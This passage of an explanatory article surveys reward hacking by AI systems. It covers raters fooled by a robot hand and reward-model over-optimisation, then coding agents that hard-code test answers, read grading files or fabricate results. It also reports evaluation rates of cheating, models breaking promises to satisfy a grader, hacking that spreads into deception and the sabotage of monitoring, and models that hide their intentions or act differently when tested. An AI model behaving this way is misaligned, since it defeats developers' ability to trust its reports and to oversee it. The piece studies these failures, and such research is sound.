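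The timing of the feedback mattered too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so its rallies went on endlessly. If comparisons continue throughout training, raters can mark down strange new behaviour when it appears.

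### The hand that seemed to grasp

In another task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI reports that the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. This fooled the raters, who rewarded it.

The reward model may have made no error here. It was meant to predict which clips raters would prefer, and they preferred clips that looked like a grasp, so it rewarded the appearance of success. More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced this. The tidying robot that pushes toys under the bed exploits a camera in a similar way, but a program scores it. Replacing the program with a person would help only if the person could see whether the task had been done.

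The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. That worked because somebody had noticed the trick and its cause was simple. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), a talk on how misjudged feedback leads to misaligned systems, gives a hypothetical case that would be harder to fix. An assistant has to book a table at a full restaurant, so it breaks into the reservation system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. The user would have to know how the assistant got the table to judge it correctly, so a better view of the screen wouldn't help.

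Dragan also describes a study that used a task with a known reward, so researchers could check the raters' judgements. Training raised the ratings while actual performance fell, because the system's output had become harder to evaluate.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Even if raters never made a mistake, a reward model would still be an imperfect copy of their judgement, because it learns from limited data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised heavily for the scores of such a copy. Since this would have required a huge number of human judgements, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. They then optimised a language model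 for the smaller models' scores and scored its answers with the gold model.

They plotted the gold score against the distance between the optimised model and the starting model, measured by KL divergence. If the starting model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The formulas use its square root, d. For best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, the gold score followed

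R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

For reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The table uses the best-of-n formula with invented coefficients. α is 1 in both columns, and β is 0.25 for the small reward model and 0.15 for the large one.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score, small reward model | Gold score, large reward model |
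|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

With the small reward model, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 10. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern, with larger reward models reaching a higher peak. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

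A larger language model did not over-optimise more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance. This is further evidence against a general rule that more capable systems exploit their rewards more, though it comes from only two model sizes.

Random error in the reward model can't easily explain why the gold score falls. If half the variation in its scores were ordinary noise, each extra point would still be worth half a point in the true score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers that are unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may score length itself, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. They had seen such answers in other experiments.

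The gold model also makes the problem look simpler than it is. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what they intend, and cite the grasping hand as an example.

### A penalty on distance

To keep a language model close to the kind of answers its reward model has learned to judge, developers commonly use the KL penalty from the traffic and insulin simulations. They train the language model to maximise

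score from the reward model − τ × KL divergence from the starting model

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this formula multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives an ordinary answer 99.9% of the time and a trick answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores the ordinary answer 1 and the trick answer 5. The trick answer's share rises to about 5% with τ at 1 and to 75% with τ at 0.5. A strong penalty can limit the effect of this error, but if the reward model scored the trick answer 10, its share would be 89% even with τ at 1.

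Whether the penalty works therefore depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if extreme errors are rare enough (light-tailed), loosening the penalty leads to ever better results. If they are more common (heavy-tailed), some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, but the paper warns that future rewards may have heavy-tailed ones.

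In experiments, the penalty has had mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early. The gold score at a given distance was the same with or without it, though they cautioned that this could depend on their training settings. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a benefit in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one. Their own method, which raised this to 59.2%, steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the model would greatly lower the score. Such peaks are often errors in the reward, but they concede that a broad, flat region of high reward can be wrong too. The same AI model supplied the preferences and judged the results, so these figures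 don't show which answers people would have preferred.

The penalty also assumes that the starting model is worth staying close to. In one experiment with automatically checked answers, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that a stronger penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it held the model to habits that training would otherwise have improved. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the penalty leaves the faulty reward unchanged and only shrinks the region over which training optimises it.

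### More data and better judges

Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well.

Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

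√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes about ln M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. When data is the limit, doubling the gain means multiplying ln M by four, which would take a developer from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The formula fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely, although a gold model again stood in for people.

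Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model experiment with recent language models as judges. When the judges gave a score straight away, every model trained on their scores eventually got worse by the gold judge's standard. Larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores kept rising, but one trained model was fooling the gold judge in the same way that the robot hand had fooled the people watching it. The researchers read the model's answers and found that it was refusing harmless requests and adding text that persuaded the judge the refusal was correct. The trick also worked on a different judge in a public benchmark, where this small model scored 89.6% for creative writing, ahead of the much stronger Gemini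 2.5. The gold judge's scores alone would have suggested that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

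OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first account, blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. The company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

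Changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer wins by 1 point. With weights of 0.5 each, the flattering answer wins by half a point, although neither signal has changed.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users. Such trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had been added as a reward in training the update, so they were poorly suited to exposing its flaws. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong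 decision.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release. It also planned to base feedback more on users' long-term satisfaction. This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes.

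### What a learned reward can and cannot fix

Learning a reward from people lets us train for goals that nobody can write down, but the reward can still be wrong because people misjudge what they see or because the reward model has no data on a new kind of behaviour. New comparisons can supply the missing data, as they did in Pong. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same total distance in k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add β × d × ln k to the gold score if the coefficients stayed the same. But if raters keep making the same mistake, new comparisons will only repeat it, so the raters need better information, such as the white lines or a record of how the assistant got the table.

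Feedback from AI judges is cheaper than feedback from people, but Wang and colleagues point out that the system then learns from one model's approximation of human values and inherits that model's blind spots.

Dragan notes that a modern language model asked to tidy a room can work out that its owner would want to keep a house of cards standing, so lack of common sense is no longer the main worry. But training rewards whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not the language model could have predicted that people would object. Using the language model's own understanding of what people want as the goal is promising, but in Dragan's example a model rejected a plan when asked to explain its answer and approved the same plan when asked for only a yes or no.

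## Language-model agents that pass the test without doing the task

A program can check some of a language model's work, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or by running code to see whether it gives the right output. Developers then need neither human raters nor a reward model trained on the raters' judgements. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), automatic checking is one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) adds that the older method of training on worked examples taught models to imitate the format of reasoning but could not take them beyond the patterns in those examples.

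In coding tasks, the model's work is usually checked with a set of unit tests. Each test runs the code on one input and compares the result with the expected one. During training, the model receives a task, writes files, runs commands and hands in its work. A script then runs the tests. In a simple setup, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

This reward avoids the careless mistakes of human raters, but it is an incomplete goal. Developers want code that works on every input users will give it, and the tests cover only a few of those inputs.

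### Three programs with the same reward

Suppose the task is to write a function that gives the number of days in a year. A year divisible by 4 has 366 days, except that a year divisible by 100 has 366 only if it is also divisible by 400. The tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2025. Three programs give these results:

| Program | 2023 (tested) | 2024 (tested) | 2025 (tested) | 2028 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
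| Full calendar rule | 365 | 366 | 365 | 366 | 365 |
| 366 if the year is divisible by 4 | 365 | 366 | 365 | 366 | 366 (wrong) |
| 366 if the year is 2024, otherwise 365 | 365 | 366 | 365 | 365 (wrong) | 365 |

All three programs pass and earn a reward of 1. The program that checks only for divisibility by 4 has an ordinary bug. The program that hard-codes 2024 contains no calendar rule and probably came from looking at the tests. Since the rewards are equal, training does not favor the correct program over the other two.

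A test for 2028 would catch the program that hard-codes 2024, but a model that can read the tests can add 2028 to its list. Hidden tests prevent this. However, they cover a limited number of inputs, and the program with the bug would still pass a hidden set that lacks a year such as 2100. An agent that works on a real computer may also be able to change the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for catching such behaviour in programming tasks, found explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

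Equal rewards leave training indifferent, but on a hard task the shortcut can earn more. Suppose that honest attempts pass 20% of the time, attempts aimed at the tests pass 95% of the time, and the model makes nine honest attempts for every shortcut. The average reward is

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.275

An algorithm such as GRPO reinforces attempts that score above the mean. Honest attempts score 0.075 below it on average, while shortcuts score 0.675 above it, so training makes shortcuts more common even though the model rarely took them at first. If honest attempts passed 95% of the time, as shortcuts do, training would no longer favor shortcuts. A developer can therefore reduce the shortcut's advantage by making it fail or by choosing tasks that the model can already do honestly fairly often. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise says that developers have to design training tasks carefully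 so that models do not settle on unintended solutions.

### Two sibling models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents cheat when they could do the task honestly. Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 cleaned data and trained a small model on it, traced faults in computer logs, made programs faster and rebuilt missing records from several files. The instructions did not mention cheating. A grader outside the agents' reach recomputed the correct answers, and a separate set of rules flagged exploits in the record of each agent's actions, so a run could count as both correct and cheating.

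In one task, an agent had to pick out certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file of grading data that listed the answers and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It made up plausible figures and handed in an empty model file, and in its written reasoning it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

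To see whether reinforcement learning contributes to such behaviour, Thaman compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and had the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without that stage. In this comparison, which *EvalSafetyGap* cites, V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%, do not overlap.

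Chance cannot easily explain such a gap, but reinforcement learning is not the only possible cause. R1-Zero also wasn't trained on the examples of good answers that V3 saw, and those examples may have discouraged V3 from cheating. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason. The breakdown by type of task deserves less weight than the totals. With ten instances of each type and six scored steps per instance, the lowest possible rate above zero is 1.7%, yet the published rates for V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8%.

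Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o cheated in 0.9% of cases and the four reasoning models in 6.8% to 11.8%. The difference is in the same direction, though these models also differ in many other ways. Reinforcement learning does not always produce a model that cheats often. Claude Opus 4.5, whose training combined reinforcement learning with a broader programme for safety and helpfulness, completed 88.5% of the tasks and never cheated on the standard versions, while o3 completed 87.9% and cheated in 11.8% of cases.

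Thaman then made the honest work harder by adding data, tightening time limits and introducing misleading inputs, while leaving the shortcuts as they were.

| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

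All thirteen models cheated more often on the hard tasks than on the standard ones. An honest solution took a median of 12 actions on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, so a shortcut saved more effort on the hard tasks. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant individually, but a cheating rate of zero on easy tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on hard ones. Cheating also rose sharply when agents had to complete five steps in a row. Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check, because the grader uses data that the agent never sees.

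### Closing the loopholes

Thaman also tested the same models in repaired environments. The repairs put grading files out of reach, verified that each step had taken place, varied the intermediate results and rejected submissions in the wrong form. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, while task success hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Protecting the grading system helped most, reducing cheating by 41.5% by itself, followed by limiting access to files, which reduced it by 36.9%.

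This result is encouraging for anyone who runs such tests, because the repairs are fairly simple and the agents could evidently do most of the work without cheating. The models were the same and only their opportunities to cheat had changed, so the result does not show that the agents became less inclined to cheat. Repairs could do more if developers made them before training, because training would then not reward the shortcuts they block.

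*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents often look for a new way to cheat after developers block an old one. It concludes that preventing all cheating is usually not feasible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Developers can also read the reasoning that models write before they act. In Thaman's tests, 72% of the exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, which usually treated the shortcut as an efficient way to work. A monitor that relied on such statements would have missed the other 28%. Using the monitor's verdict as part of the reward is also risky. Rogero cites work by OpenAI researchers in which models trained this way kept hacking but wrote reasoning that hid their intentions.

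### When the grader and the developer disagree

A model might cheat out of habit, or because it is reward-seeking, meaning it does what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, looked for reward-seeking in o3. They used four snapshots of the model, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

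To change what the snapshots believed about their grader without revealing the experiment, the researchers trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and internal memos, that described what the grader rewards. A capable model may disbelieve such a claim in its instructions or recognise it as a test. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the snapshots could not produce the result by imitating behaviour they had read about.

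Each measurement used two copies of a snapshot. One copy read that the grader favours a certain coding style, such as double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

grader gap = share using double quotes when the grader favours them − share using double quotes when the leadership favours them

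The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both parties, positive for one that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows the leadership. The two must want different things, because a model that had read only about the grader might reasonably assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the opposing party was OpenAI's leadership, the users or a fictional EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the researchers set those other parties against one another. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later snapshots had just learned the documents better, because that should have widened those gaps too. The rise in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others, and the researchers do not know why.

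They then replaced coding style with a choice that matters more. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by using the tool. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
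| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late snapshot usually did what it thought the grader wanted, and some of its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict. The results were similar in a test where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

The gaps are more informative than the individual rates. Both sets of documents pushed the early snapshot's rate well below its previous level, perhaps because so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The rates also do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, since these snapshots came from a run without safety training. The study links reinforcement learning to a change in the model more strongly than Thaman's comparison does, because it follows one model through one run. But it is only one run,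 and without a matching run on different rewards, nobody can tell which features of the training caused the change.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, the leadership or the users. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader, but the method could also be somewhat overstating how much models favour graders.

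### Whether cheating spreads

A model that has learned to write "366 if the year is 2024" might have picked up only a bad coding habit. Or it might have learned that passing the check matters more than doing what the developer asked, which would affect its behaviour in many other situations.

Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points on a coding style unrelated to cheating, so the model had apparently learned more than specific ways to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Learning to hack can evidently make a model much more sensitive to graders, but the size of the effect depends on the model or on how thoroughly it learned to hack.

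Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for more serious effects in a study published in November 2025. According to Thaman, the model learned to hack during reinforcement learning in coding environments with tools. Rogero reports that other unwanted behaviour rose drastically, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research, although the training had rewarded only the hacking. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who checked the model only by chatting with it would have thought the problem was gone.

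The remedy that worked better was to tell the model during training that hacking was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still hacks and earns the reward, but it is following its instructions. Højmark and colleagues explain that this narrows the difference between what the developer asks for and what the grader rewards, so training puts less pressure on the model to satisfy one at the expense of the other. Similarly, asking a child to play a thief in a school play is unlikely to encourage stealing.

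Telling a model that it may cheat does not make it do the task properly. It also leaves the developer with a model that has practised cheating and may keep cheating once the permission is gone, unless something prevents it. Rogero notes that why the method works is poorly understood, that later research has found gaps in it, and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it as one of several defences. In one of the later papers, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) warn that common remedies can hide the wider misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

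Other experiments had similar results. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* uses short artificial tasks, each with a single prompt that describes the job, how the reward is calculated and which commands are available. Thaman cites a separate study by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which models trained on many harmless hacks also hacked in new settings and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. In August 2026, Anthropic again found that models which had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) (Ukrainian for "OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat much less than competitors").

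In these experiments, researchers deliberately let models learn to hack. The results show that the habit can spread, but not how much it spreads in ordinary training, where developers try to remove hackable tasks and add safety training afterwards.

### How often models cheat

In June 2025, the evaluation organisation METR published the share of runs in which a leading model cheated under different instructions, and Rogero reproduces the results. The model cheated in 80% of runs both with the original prompt and when the prompt added "Please do not cheat." The rate was 70% when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only the methods the task's designer intended. Every figure is a multiple of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 runs per prompt. That would be too few to conclude that any of the requests raised or lowered the rate, but none of them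 solved the problem.

Instructions had a larger effect in a study of 22 models by the security company Dreadnode a year later. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave the models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three prompts. They cheated in 33.0% of runs with the first prompt and in 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more with stricter prompts, and some of the cheating overall moved from searching the internet to probing the test's infrastructure.

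The study also shows how cheating distorts measurements of ability. With the original prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Coding benchmarks have a similar problem. Rogero reports that the company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix software. In 63% of the successful attempts, the auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A professional programmer would be right to use a published fix, so retrieving one is cheating only because the benchmark is meant to measure what the model can work out for itself.

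The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published rates for five models in July 2026. In its tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters while staying within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any attempt to reach the goal by going outside those rules, whether or not it works, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures:

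| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview probably is not. AISI used an AI monitor to find the attempts and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

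AISI found no clear trend in this behaviour with capability and concluded that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, matter a great deal. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. One model, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI lists military decision-making among the areas where unintended actions could do the most harm, and researchers have already tried language models as decision-makers in simulated crises.

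By December 2026, the best models were cheating much less on at least one new test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that specialises in AI security, includes a reward hacking test of 20 models on 25 scenarios. Its own pages give rates for recent OpenAI and Google models. InternetUA reports the figures for Claude and Grok, and both it and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, give the highest rate:

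| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate among Google's three models is almost eight times the lowest, so knowing the developer isn't enough to predict the rate. Small differences at the top mean little. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had four variants, for example, there would be 500 runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would represent four runs.

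METR and Gray Swan use different tasks and define cheating differently, so the fall from METR's 80% to Gray Swan's 0.8% doesn't show a hundredfold improvement. Besides tampering with the scorer, Gray Swan counts reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That is closer to the side effects in the box world than to a program written to fool its tests. Comparing models within one evaluation is safer than comparing rates across evaluations.

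### Better goals or better recognition of tests?

A low rate could mean that a model has come to care about doing the task as intended, or at least reliably does so out of habit. It could also mean that the model recognises when somebody is checking for cheating and behaves accordingly. The rate alone cannot show which explanation is right. When the late snapshot of o3 believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise in only 9% of runs. An evaluator who saw only those runs could not have known that a different belief about the grader would raise the figure to 87%.

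Anthropic cautions, in describing its own audits, that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model may still recognise a kind of test it has met before. Recognising a test lowers the rate of cheating only if the model has also learned that testers disapprove of cheating and has some tendency to act on this. Low rates are therefore evidence that training has changed something, though they do not show what.

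How often a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested may not show how often it notices. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned this far less than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol may have noticed tests less often, which would make its behaviour in them more representative, or it may have noticed them just as often without writing it down, which would make the tests harder to interpret.

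*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues for the more worrying reading of a later model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra does better than Sol on a difficult security test while writing far less, so the essay concludes that it is probably more aware of tests and mentions them less. This is plausible, but a model that works more efficiently would also write less. The argument gives a reason to distrust counts of what the model writes, but it doesn't show that Astra's good behaviour depends on being tested.

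Studies of the models' internal activity give more direct evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal pattern that represents the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the pattern was affecting what the model did. This does not yet show that a low cheating rate depends on that pattern.

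*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes an exchange in which an OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed with a critic that a low rate of cheating is not the same as alignment, but maintained that Astra was in a real sense more aligned than Sol. Both points can be right. A model that rarely cheats on tests benefits a customer whose tasks resemble them, whatever its reasons for not cheating. Those reasons matter more when the work is harder than the tests or when nobody can check it.

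A better experiment would vary what a model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and test whether the rate stays low. Nobody has published such a result for the models at the top of Gray Swan's table. Another approach is to study ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. It found high rates of both, with severe cases in nearly 2% of the transcripts. But ordinary sessions rarely come with a hidden set of correct answers, so it is harder to establish what the model should have done.

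## Fighter aircraft trained in simulated dogfights

A dogfight is a close-range battle in which each pilot tries to get into position to shoot the other down. DARPA, the US military's research agency, chose dogfighting as its first challenge for AI pilots, partly because it is a self-contained problem that a program can learn well. A coding agent can pass a test without doing its task, but the task in DARPA's contest was to get a high score, so the important question is how closely the score resembled air combat.

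### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The contest, called the AlphaDogfight Trials, ran from September 2019 to August 2020. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes it from the perspective of the organisers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Eight teams, including small companies, a university institute and Lockheed Martin, each supplied a program to fly a simulated F-16. At the first trial, in November 2019, the programs struggled just to stay in the air, according to Aviation Week's article *DARPA*. Nine months later Heron Systems, a small company, won its semi-final by 17 kills to 2 and the final against Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4.

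Heron's agent, Falco, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Falco won 5–0, getting most of its kills at the merge, when the two aircraft first meet. Banger lasted longest in the fifth fight, after changing tactics and taking the fight down towards the minimum altitude. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

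Falco trained by reinforcement learning for about five weeks, in billions of simulated dogfights against a league of 102 other agents. Its match with Banger lasted ten minutes and included only five fights, but the result was lopsided enough to leave little doubt that Falco was better at this particular game.

### A score that paid for getting close

The game had no bullets and no trigger. An agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from its own nose, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet. Pope and colleagues give the rule:

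damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

Outside the cone or that range, the damage was zero. Damage per second was 0.2 at 2,500 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 1.0 at 500 feet, so one second at 500 feet did as much damage as five seconds at 2,500. Closer shots were harder to hold, because the cone was about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet and 17 feet across at 500. An agent won if its opponent's health reached zero or if the opponent dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor known as the hard deck. If neither agent had won after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

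Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, closing at 1,250 feet per second. An agent that keeps its aim from 3,000 feet down to 500 does damage for two seconds, for a total of 1.0. If it turns away at 800 feet, it gives up only the last 12% of that distance but loses 23% of the damage. An agent that continues to 500 feet is then 0.4 seconds from a collision.

Something like this decided the final. Lockheed's agent got 7% more shots than Heron's, but from further away, so each did less damage on average. It also appeared to break off its attack inside 800 feet, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Most of the fights ended in the first exchange, leaving Heron's agent with only a little health.

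Heron's narrow margins point to another omission in the simulator's reward, which counted the damage an agent dealt but not the damage it took. An agent that finished a fight with 5% of its health got as much credit as one that finished untouched, and survival mattered only because a destroyed aircraft can do no more damage. An air force that has to pay for its aircraft, and may have people in them, would want a wider margin. Pope and colleagues suggest that their losing agent might make a better wingman where self-preservation matters most. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the scoring rule supports their point.

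### The safety rules that the simulation left out

To prevent collisions, US pilots practising dogfighting in real aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take gunshots at angles of more than 135 degrees, which rules out nearly head-on shots. The simulation included neither limit, and Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely".

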